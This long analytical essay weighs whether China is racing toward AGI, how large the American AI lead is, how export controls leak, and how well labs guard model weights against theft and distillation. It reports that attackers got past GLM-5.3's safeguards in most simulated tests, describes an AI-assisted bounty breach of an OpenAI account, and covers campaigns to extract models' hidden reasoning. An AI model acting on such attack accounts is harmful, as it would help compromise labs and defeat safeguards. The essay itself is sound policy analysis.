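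Chinese state funding also favors chips and AI adoption over AGI. China's main chip fund, the Big Fund, raised 344 billion yuan for its third phase in 2024. The national AI fund, set up the following year, has about 60 billion yuan for the whole AI industry, which is less than DeepSeek alone raised in its second round. State banks lend on a much larger scale. Bank of China promised the AI industry at least a trillion yuan of financing over five years, and by the end of 2025 loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan, according to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society in the DigiChina forum. But most of those firms are not trying to build AGI. A loan to a robot maker, for example, funds the kind of adoption that AI+ is meant to promote.

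Under the plan, leading firms would even have more freedom to choose their own technical routes and research partners when they take on state projects. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University explains this as an attempt to fix Chinese businesses' long-standing failure to use discoveries made at state universities. Whatever the reason, giving firms this freedom suggests that the state is not preparing to take over the labs.

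### Committed to leading, or busy with adoption?

An Anthropic essay makes one of the strongest cases that Beijing is determined to win. It describes the Communist Party as "highly motivated to establish China as the leading AI power" and cites tens of billions of dollars in state investment. Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, gave senators a similar account in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). He quoted President Xi Jinping telling a Politburo study session in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative" in AI, and concluded that China was "mobilizing vast national resources" to overtake the United States.

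Xi's words are good evidence of a wish to lead, but weaker evidence of a race to AGI, because the gap he described was in "basic theory and key core technologies", which covers chips as well as models. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it competes with Chinese labs and campaigns for tighter chip controls, but that is no reason to dismiss its evidence. In its essay, the company warns that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line, and it treats adoption as a front on which China could win even with slightly worse models.

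Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI." He thinks they want to put AI to use and are supporting everything from chips to applications to do so. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also interprets the five-year plan as putting broad use ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials who want AI throughout the economy in forms they can "monitor and steer".

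Some who hold this view think the race to AGI is largely an American invention. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how officials in the Biden administration, where Chhabra then worked, came to fear that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would dominate. The Wire China describes American companies using the contest with China to argue for more energy, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. In their view, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are mainly racing one another, and use China as a reason the government shouldn't slow them down.

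This explains much about Washington but is less convincing about China. Liang openly wants AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. So some Chinese companies are in the race even if the Chinese state is not. A government that wants better chips, more computing power and leading AI companies will help those labs, whatever its planners think of AGI.

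China's choices may also reflect the resources it can get. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the emphasis on other kinds of progress partly to constraints on the industry and partly to official policy. A country short of advanced chips has good reason to concentrate on efficient models and practical uses, so its behaviour now can't show what it would do with ten times as many chips. The adoption reading could therefore be right about 2026, and Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true later.

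Chinese views may also be shifting. In November 2026 the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) says the article did not call for slowing down and may not signal a change of policy. It also reports that Chinese lab leaders talk openly about AI that improves itself, and that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but have not yet accepted the idea of superintelligence. If party leaders came to accept it, the modest half-sentence in the five-year plan would soon be out of date.

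### What a secret project would leave behind

Public plans can't rule out a secret programme, which was Kuiken's worry. But a project on the scale of the leading American labs would be hard to hide completely, because it would need very large numbers of chips and perhaps a gigawatt or more of electricity, enough for a large city. Satellite images can show substations, cooling equipment and construction, but not what the chips are doing. The state could also hide a project inside an ordinary company's data centre, where a lot of chips would not look unusual.

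The strongest sign of a state-run race would be the government pooling companies' chips at one site. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek compete for scarce processors, and a government racing to AGI would take some that they use to serve customers. Cloud services would become scarcer or more expensive while that site kept growing. Higher prices alone would be weak evidence, because export controls and a worldwide shortage of memory chips are already pushing prices up. But customers and investors would probably notice if the companies lost access to their own chips.

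Another clue would be a group of well-known Chinese researchers leaving competing labs at about the same time and then ceasing to publish. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made a similar inference in 1942, when he saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A general decline in open publication would be less informative, since companies also keep secrets for profit. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs are already keeping more of their best models closed, and a company about to sell shares might do that without government prompting.

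More state investment, military purchases and speeches about technological leadership hardly distinguish the two readings, because we would expect them under the adoption reading too. The defence publisher Janes reports that the five-year plan puts "intelligentised" warfare at the centre of military modernisation, but an army can pursue that with today's AI. Orders redirecting companies from products to a common research goal would be much stronger evidence of a state race to AGI. So far the public record contains a lot of encouragement but no such order.

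### The German bomb that wasn't coming

The United States began the Manhattan Project partly because it mistakenly believed it was racing Germany to build an atomic bomb. The belief was reasonable at first, because scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had outstanding physicists and had taken control of uranium mines in Czechoslovakia. Germany did start a nuclear programme, but in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the work continued as a fairly small effort to build a reactor.

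The Allies found convincing evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme only in November 1944, when their investigators searched the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg. By then the American project had factories, tens of thousands of workers and its own momentum. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he learned that there was no serious German programme. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan, which the Allies had never feared as a rival in building one.

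The comparison supports some of Kuiken's caution, because waiting for proof in 1941 would have been a gamble. It also shows that a programme can continue after the threat that justified it has gone, which is a reason to decide in advance what evidence would end one. Governments can also underestimate a rival. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, CIA analysts judged mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

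## How large is the American lead?

Anyone can download many of China's best AI models and test them, so the American lead is much easier to measure than the Soviet bomb programme was in 1949. In most recent tests, the best Chinese models are roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones. The United States probably has five to seven times as much computing power as China can use. Whether the American lead will last depends largely on why this advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only a few months.

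### How many months behind are Chinese models?

The most recent estimate is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. It uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads among open-weight models.

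The figure depends heavily on the day it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, and counting from that date would cut the initial lag to 52 days. On another Artificial Analysis score, Kimi ranked second in the world at its launch, with 55 points to 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

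Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the average was around three months in October 2025. It also lists a seven-month lag on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

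The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The lag may therefore be larger on long tasks than on short ones, although AISI treats the attack simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

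AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released in 2025, so Chinese models seemed to be catching up. But it warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the big jumps that two closed American models made in April 2026. Barry's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, which may mean that those jumps widened the gap again.

### What public models leave out

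Public tests can make the follower look closer than it is, because developers can train on the published questions, or on very similar material, without intending to cheat. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions were secret.

American labs also have unreleased models. Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score privately well before the date he counts from. If an American lab keeps a model for five months before releasing it and a Chinese lab releases a similar one after a month, the real gap between them is four months longer than the gap in release dates. This difference could be important, because Anthropic and OpenAI made their December cryptography discoveries with unreleased models.

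The tests can also overstate the American lead. If Chinese labs are keeping more of their best models closed, as Anthropic reports, tests of open-weight models will miss some of China's progress. AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

These figures all measure how long ago American models could first do what Chinese models do now, not how long China will need to match today's American models. That could take longer than the measured lag if Chinese labs are running short of chips, or if they have depended on copying American models and lose the chance to do so.

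### The gap in computing power

In its May 2026 essay, Anthropic reported that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic has a commercial interest, but its figures for Huawei are, if anything, too high. They match the high estimate in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. That estimate assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. If Huawei made half as many, the figures would be under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

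Epoch AI modelled Huawei's supplies separately and also estimated that Huawei's 2026 AI chips would have just under 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. It expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million, with each Nvidia chip able to do roughly seven times as much arithmetic. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, Huawei reaches only 6% of Nvidia's total.

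Huawei's immediate problem is a shortage of memory. AI processors need stacks of very fast memory beside them, and China has only begun to make these in quantity. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch expects to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made stacks, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

But Huawei is only one source of chips for Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they can use the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s in total, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 900,000 of these are Chinese-made. Chinese firms bought 460,000 legally from abroad, smugglers brought in around 450,000, and the firms rent roughly a million more in other countries. The total is more than an eighth of the world's AI compute.

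Other counts give similar proportions. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives China 15% and all other foreign countries 10%, which leaves 75% for the United States. By these figures America has five to seven times as much compute as China, while Nvidia makes about 25 times as much as Huawei. Anthropic also cites a study forecasting an elevenfold American advantage if Washington tightens its restrictions, a policy Anthropic supports.

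More compute would be valuable even if the two countries' models were equally good. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares copies of a model to workers: a country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many copies.

### How export controls work, and where they leak

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of AI chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, and Washington banned those a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but very good memory. This made it poor for training models but excellent for running them. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025.

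A second set of controls covers the machines that make chips. The Netherlands and Japan cooperate in these controls, as the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* explains. Without the most advanced machines, Chinese factories fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

Smuggling is the best-known leak in the export controls, and estimates of its scale are very rough. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after a single criminal case, in which prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

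Renting chips was a larger leak, and it was legal until recently. The law restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. ChinaTalk doubts that such chips are much use for large training runs, because of delays in communicating with distant data centres. This doubt is hard to reconcile with a Financial Times report, which Anthropic cites, that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia.

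In 2026 Washington first loosened its controls on chip exports to China and then tightened them. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is better than any Chinese chip, and in January the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case. Chinese customers could buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sold in the United States, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. In March the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published an estimate that the rule allowed sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year (IFP 2026).

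Few of these chips may have reached China. Officials had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China, despite having American permission (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

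The same month, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) says the rule took effect on 19 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay. If officials enforce it well, the rule will reduce China's access to rented chips, which are probably its largest single source of compute, though it may do less about chips already installed abroad.

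### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

The main argument against the controls is that they give Huawei customers. Chinese labs prefer Nvidia, partly because Huawei's software is years behind. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, and had to go back to Nvidia. But when labs have no alternative, they find the faults, and Huawei can fix them for the next lab. Epoch thinks this has begun but is at an early stage. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors.

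Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022. The Institute for Progress adds in a separate analysis that the government will use purchasing rules to keep up demand for Chinese chips whatever America sells, so exports would add to China's compute without weakening Huawei. This argument is good on subsidies but less convincing on software, because Huawei learns most from the best private labs, and they still buy Nvidia chips when they can.

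Even if the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, the effect will take years to matter. Epoch calculates that, under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, only 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Whether the controls are worthwhile therefore depends partly on when AGI arrives. If it arrives before 2030, the United States will have benefited from the controls before most of the harm appears, but if it arrives in 2040, the controls may have helped to create a stronger competitor.

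### From a compute advantage to a lead in months

A simple formula connects the two kinds of gap. Effective compute is the amount of computing power a developer uses, adjusted for how efficiently its algorithms use it. Suppose the leader has R times as much as the follower, and both countries' effective compute grows G times a year. After t years the follower has grown by a factor of G multiplied by itself t times, and it reaches the leader's present level when that factor equals R. Solving for t and converting to months gives:

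lead in months = 12 × ln R / ln G

The result depends on how fast effective compute grows. McGuire reports that the compute used to train the most advanced models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, which supports a G of about 4 if we count hardware alone. Algorithms also improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, or a 2.8-fold gain each year. Multiplying the two rates gives a G of about 12.

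| Compute advantage (R) | Basis | Lead if G = 4 | Lead if G = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Shares from AI Futures Project | 14 months | 8 months |
| 7 | Shares from Bogaart and colleagues | 17 months | 9 months |
| 11 | Forecast cited by Anthropic | 21 months | 12 months |
| 25 | Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | 28 months | 16 months |

An elevenfold compute advantage should therefore produce a lead of 12 to 21 months, close to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure by stopping the leaks. The observed gap of three to seven months is much smaller. With a G of 12, a four-month lag corresponds to only a 2.3-fold compute advantage.

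Much of the discrepancy disappears if we set R to the present advantage of five to seven times instead of the forecast elevenfold. At the faster growth rate, that gives a lead of eight or nine months, in line with the results on secret tests.

The national total also exaggerates the advantage of any one American lab. Several American companies train competing models, and they use a large share of their chips to serve customers. A Chinese lab only has to keep up with the largest training run of one competitor, so it can stay close by concentrating its chips, even if China has far fewer overall.

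Followers also have an easier job than leaders. A lab at the frontier pays for many experiments that fail, while the labs behind it can see which approaches worked, read the published research and train on the outputs of the leader's models. The formula leaves out these advantages because it assumes that everyone has equally good algorithms and pays the full cost of research.

Labs trained today's models partly on chips from before the gap in production became so wide. RAND suggested in 2025 that export controls might hinder China more as training clusters grew, since China needs about 300,000 of Huawei's older chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. If so, the American lead should now start to lengthen, but the three- and four-month estimates from 2026 don't yet show that happening.

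### Why a few months may matter more than they used to

Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can do, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a three-month lead means the leader's models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower's, and a seven-month lead means 3.9 times as long. If the best American model could manage a 24-hour task, a model three months behind would manage about 13 hours and one seven months behind about six. If the time horizon doubled only once a year, the same leads would mean tasks just 1.2 and 1.5 times as long.

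Under the formula, faster progress in both countries shortens the American lead in months even if China gains no ground. If research doubled in speed in both countries, the lead from an elevenfold compute advantage would fall from 12 months to six, but China would still have an eleventh of the compute, and each month would contain twice as much progress. A shrinking lead in months is therefore weak evidence that China is catching up. Nobody has published an assessment of a Chinese lab like METR's of Anthropic, so it is unclear whether both sides are speeding up.

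Cybersecurity shows what a lead of a few months can make possible. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help, and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Within about five months Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, which also has strong abilities of this kind. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past its safeguards at least 64% of the time in simulated tests. Epoch's researchers then had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

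The lead gave defenders a useful head start, and a hostile state with the same lead could have used it to attack. But the lead was temporary, and longer tasks are not necessarily more decisive.

### Who is spending more?

American companies are outspending China by a wide margin. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, though that figure, like the Chinese figures, includes ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. McGuire finds that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the ratio will reach nine in 2027. AI Futures Project estimates that American spending on AI chips was about four times Chinese spending in 2025.

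Chinese public money does not come close to filling the gap. The latest phase of the main chip fund, the national AI fund and Bank of China's five-year financing promise add up to about $210 billion at the exchange rate of DeepSeek's last funding round. Even if China spent all of that in one year, it would be only a third of what the four American companies planned to spend. The sum leaves out other banks, local governments and any secret military budget, but these would have to be twice as large as the sum itself to make up the difference.

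Construction and engineers cost less in China, but the AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls have made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

The claim that private companies will lose because a state can outspend them therefore has little support at present. China could afford to match the four companies' spending, which would take roughly 3% of its annual output, but it cannot buy enough chips. McGuire thinks the lack of chips is the main reason Chinese cloud companies invest so little. American private spending, however, depends on investors who expect a return and can change their minds. The government might have to step in if they did, or if the next generation of data centres cost more than they would risk. Unless that happens, an American national project would have to offer something other than money.

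### Electricity and adoption

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and McGuire ranks it equal or ahead in every ingredient of AI except advanced computing power. Its advantage in electricity is worth less while chips are scarce. Huawei's data centre in Hohhot, one of the largest in China, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and needs 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At that rate, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need a little under two gigawatts, well under 1% of the generating capacity that China now adds each year.

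The United States has the opposite problem. Even if Nvidia's chips needed half as much power for the same work, its 2026 output would require about 24 gigawatts, most of it in the United States. Cheap electricity lets China use inefficient chips, and would become a major advantage if Chinese factories learned to make enough of them. American companies could then be waiting for power stations while their Chinese competitors expanded.

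China may also be ahead in putting AI to work, though this is harder to measure. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of these don't run on advanced AI, but the factories that use them are obvious customers for it. Chinese models are also cheaper to run. One run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

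However, Anthropic says that companies still use Chinese open-weight models less than leading closed models. The chip shortage also restricts adoption, because a model uses compute every time it answers a question. If Beijing meets its adoption targets for 2030, its labs will probably have to compete with those users for the same scarce processors.

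## Can companies keep their models from being stolen?

Theft could end the American lead faster than any Chinese research programme. Training a frontier model takes years of research and an enormous number of chips, but the finished model is just "a large file on a computer", as Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness. A thief who copies that file skips both the research and the training.

If China stole a model, it would still need chips to run it, and it has far fewer than the United States. The lab that built the model would also keep improving its own copy, so it could build a new lead. Neither would help much if AGI can bring a decisive advantage within months, because a well-timed theft would give both countries the same chance of gaining it.

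### Weights, secrets and answers

Copying the weights is only one kind of leak. Staff can also take the secret research methods that make a lab's training work, and rivals with ordinary access to a model can distil it by training their own model on its outputs.

Stolen weights give a thief the current model, and stolen research secrets help the thief build the next one. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, then by the formula that links compute to months, stealing a method that makes training three times as efficient saves a follower roughly five months. Distillation transfers only some of a model's abilities, and a follower can't start until it can use the model.

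Weights are the easiest of these to guard, because a lab can keep them in a few places. But the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' laptops, though this is becoming less common. Research secrets are harder to guard because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list 44 ways to attack them and point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. Distillation is even harder to prevent, because rivals can train their models on the answers that the lab sells.

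### The five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, introduced the scale usually used to rate how well a lab protects its model weights. The scale defines each level by the strongest attacker the lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
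| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, for a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

At SL5, a lab would keep its most valuable weights on isolated networks at guarded sites, let very few people near them and check its hardware for tampering. It would also limit how fast data could leave. A trillion-parameter model's weights might fill a terabyte. If the outgoing connections carried at most a million bytes a second in total, copying the weights out would take more than eleven days, which would give defenders time to notice. Answers to users could still get through because they are mostly short text.

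RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. A first detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out only in May 2026. It describes SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers, which falls short of a guarantee.

In their security documents, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind claims that a lab could stop a determined state. Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025 to keep out criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was out of reach. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends roughly SL4 for a model that could fully automate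 AI research, but says that whether DeepMind adopts the framework's measures may depend on what other developers do.

### What has leaked so far

The most alarming claims come from Gladstone AI, a consultancy that interviewed more than 100 people for *America's Superintelligence Project*. In an earlier investigation, lab insiders had told Gladstone that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Another former researcher said labs tried to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the US government. Gladstone concluded that Beijing might at times know more than Washington about OpenAI's latest advances.

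These claims are anonymous, and no one has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier lab's weights. Researchers can easily see that their lab's security is poor, but they may only be guessing about what spies have taken. Gladstone also reported in April 2025 that most labs had improved their security somewhat since its first investigation.

The publicly documented cases mostly involve research secrets and code. In early 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking documents about the company's AI chips and data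 centres while setting up a business in China. That spring, criminals compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and reached some internal code, but OpenAI found no evidence that they had obtained its core intellectual property (Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*).

In July 2026 a security start-up called Hacktron got into an OpenAI employee's account, which let it read the company's private code and submit changes. Hacktron was looking for flaws under OpenAI's bounty programme, so it proposed one harmless change, avoided sensitive code and reported the problem. OpenAI fixed its side of the problem the same day and paid $6,500, according to 李's *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了”* ("Fighting magic with magic: OpenAI gets 'hacked' by Claude"). The operation took less than 72 hours. *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude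 in under 72 hours* (Collins, 2026) reports that the team had struggled with one Anthropic model and succeeded when a better one came out.

Hacktron did not show that it could reach the weights. But its success is a problem for RAND's scale, which measures attackers by their people, time and money. Attackers who use AI need less of all three, so defences that would have stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may not stop one now. Labs can also use AI to find their own weaknesses, though in this case OpenAI heard about the flaw from outsiders.

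### Distillation and the Chinese reply

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of copying the capabilities of American models without breaking in. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The three American security agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since late 2024, evading rules that bar them from access. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work and say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

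Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes an OpenAI open-weight model, which anyone may download. These mistakes don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason to want to see the underlying evidence.

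OpenAI later reported, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026), that operators had been trying since early July to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the internal working that a model does before it answers. This reasoning can reveal more about how to reproduce a model's abilities than the answer alone. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but gave no hard evidence.

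China's foreign ministry dismissed the American advisory as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry said that distillation is a common and neutral technique, that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that Washington wants to protect a monopoly. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese firms. Outside experts had already questioned the charge against Moonshot in July, citing a lack of evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

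The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the American agencies also call it a legitimate technique. But the ministry did not answer the charge that Chinese companies evade access rules. An article in a Chinese state-owned outlet, cited by Anthropic, gives that charge some support by describing distillation of American models as a "back door" that Chinese labs depend on. Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that what the company calls distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that existing law is unclear.

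Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves Chinese labs. A secret government model would be safe from distillation, but so would a company's model that never went on sale. For models on sale, the agencies recommend that labs share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Honest customers whom a lab wrongly suspects could then get worse answers.

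### What the government could add

Companies can check a job applicant's references, but they cannot search intelligence files for the applicant's foreign contacts or intercept a foreign spy agency's communications to learn what it plans to steal. The government can do both, and it can provide guarded sites and send expert teams to test a lab's defences. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes another attempt, and this one aims to reach that level without sacrificing productivity.

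The government can provide all of this help without owning or running a lab. The Pentagon already oversees security at roughly 10,000 private companies that do classified work. The threat of prison, which Aschenbrenner thinks only the state can supply, also protects private companies to some extent. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, someone who steals a company's trade secrets for a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years. Classification would go further, because it can make disclosure a crime even when no foreign government benefits.

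The government could also require labs to report breaches. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about its 2023 breach, which was lawful, so the FBI could not check whether the hacker worked for a state. OpenAI believed the hacker did not, but a counterintelligence agency would be better able to judge.

A lab also needs a reason to accept the help. One former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone, as a guess, that the company's leaders probably understood the danger but tolerated it because they expected at most a light punishment for bad security, whereas falling behind would lose them power and glory. If that is right, free advice from the government would do little to improve security, and labs might respond much more to a penalty or a threat to close an insecure data centre.

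### The price of secrecy

Security at the lower levels is fairly easy to achieve. For research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the first two of their five levels mostly extend ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification and divides staff into groups that know only what they need for their own work. A researcher who cannot ask a colleague in another group why an experiment failed may have to repeat it. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel, remote work and communication, and some of these measures might take years to prepare.

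We can estimate when such a slowdown is worthwhile. Suppose a lab is six months ahead and strict security slows its research by 20%. After a year it has lost 2.4 months of progress, which leaves a lead of 3.6 months if the follower keeps up its pace. A theft would have erased the whole lead. Even security that stops all theft therefore preserves more of the lead on average only if the chance of theft within the year would otherwise exceed 40%. With a lead of three months, the threshold rises to 80%, because there is less to protect. A slowdown of 10% would halve both thresholds.

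If states are regularly stealing weights, as Gladstone's insiders claimed, strict security easily passes this test. The case for it is also stronger if China's progress depends on leaks, because stopping them would slow China too. The calculation covers only the race between the two countries, but keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists could justify a slowdown even without that race.

The loss of talent could do more harm. American security clearances normally require citizenship, and many of the best AI researchers in the United States are foreign. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of top-tier AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Gladstone treats the large number of Chinese nationals in the labs as a serious risk, because Beijing can pressure them through relatives at home. But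 Chhabra told senators that the United States "benefits enormously" from foreign talent, including many Chinese nationals, and that China's domestic supply of talent makes it less vulnerable to disruption. A researcher dismissed by an American lab might take years of knowledge to DeepSeek.

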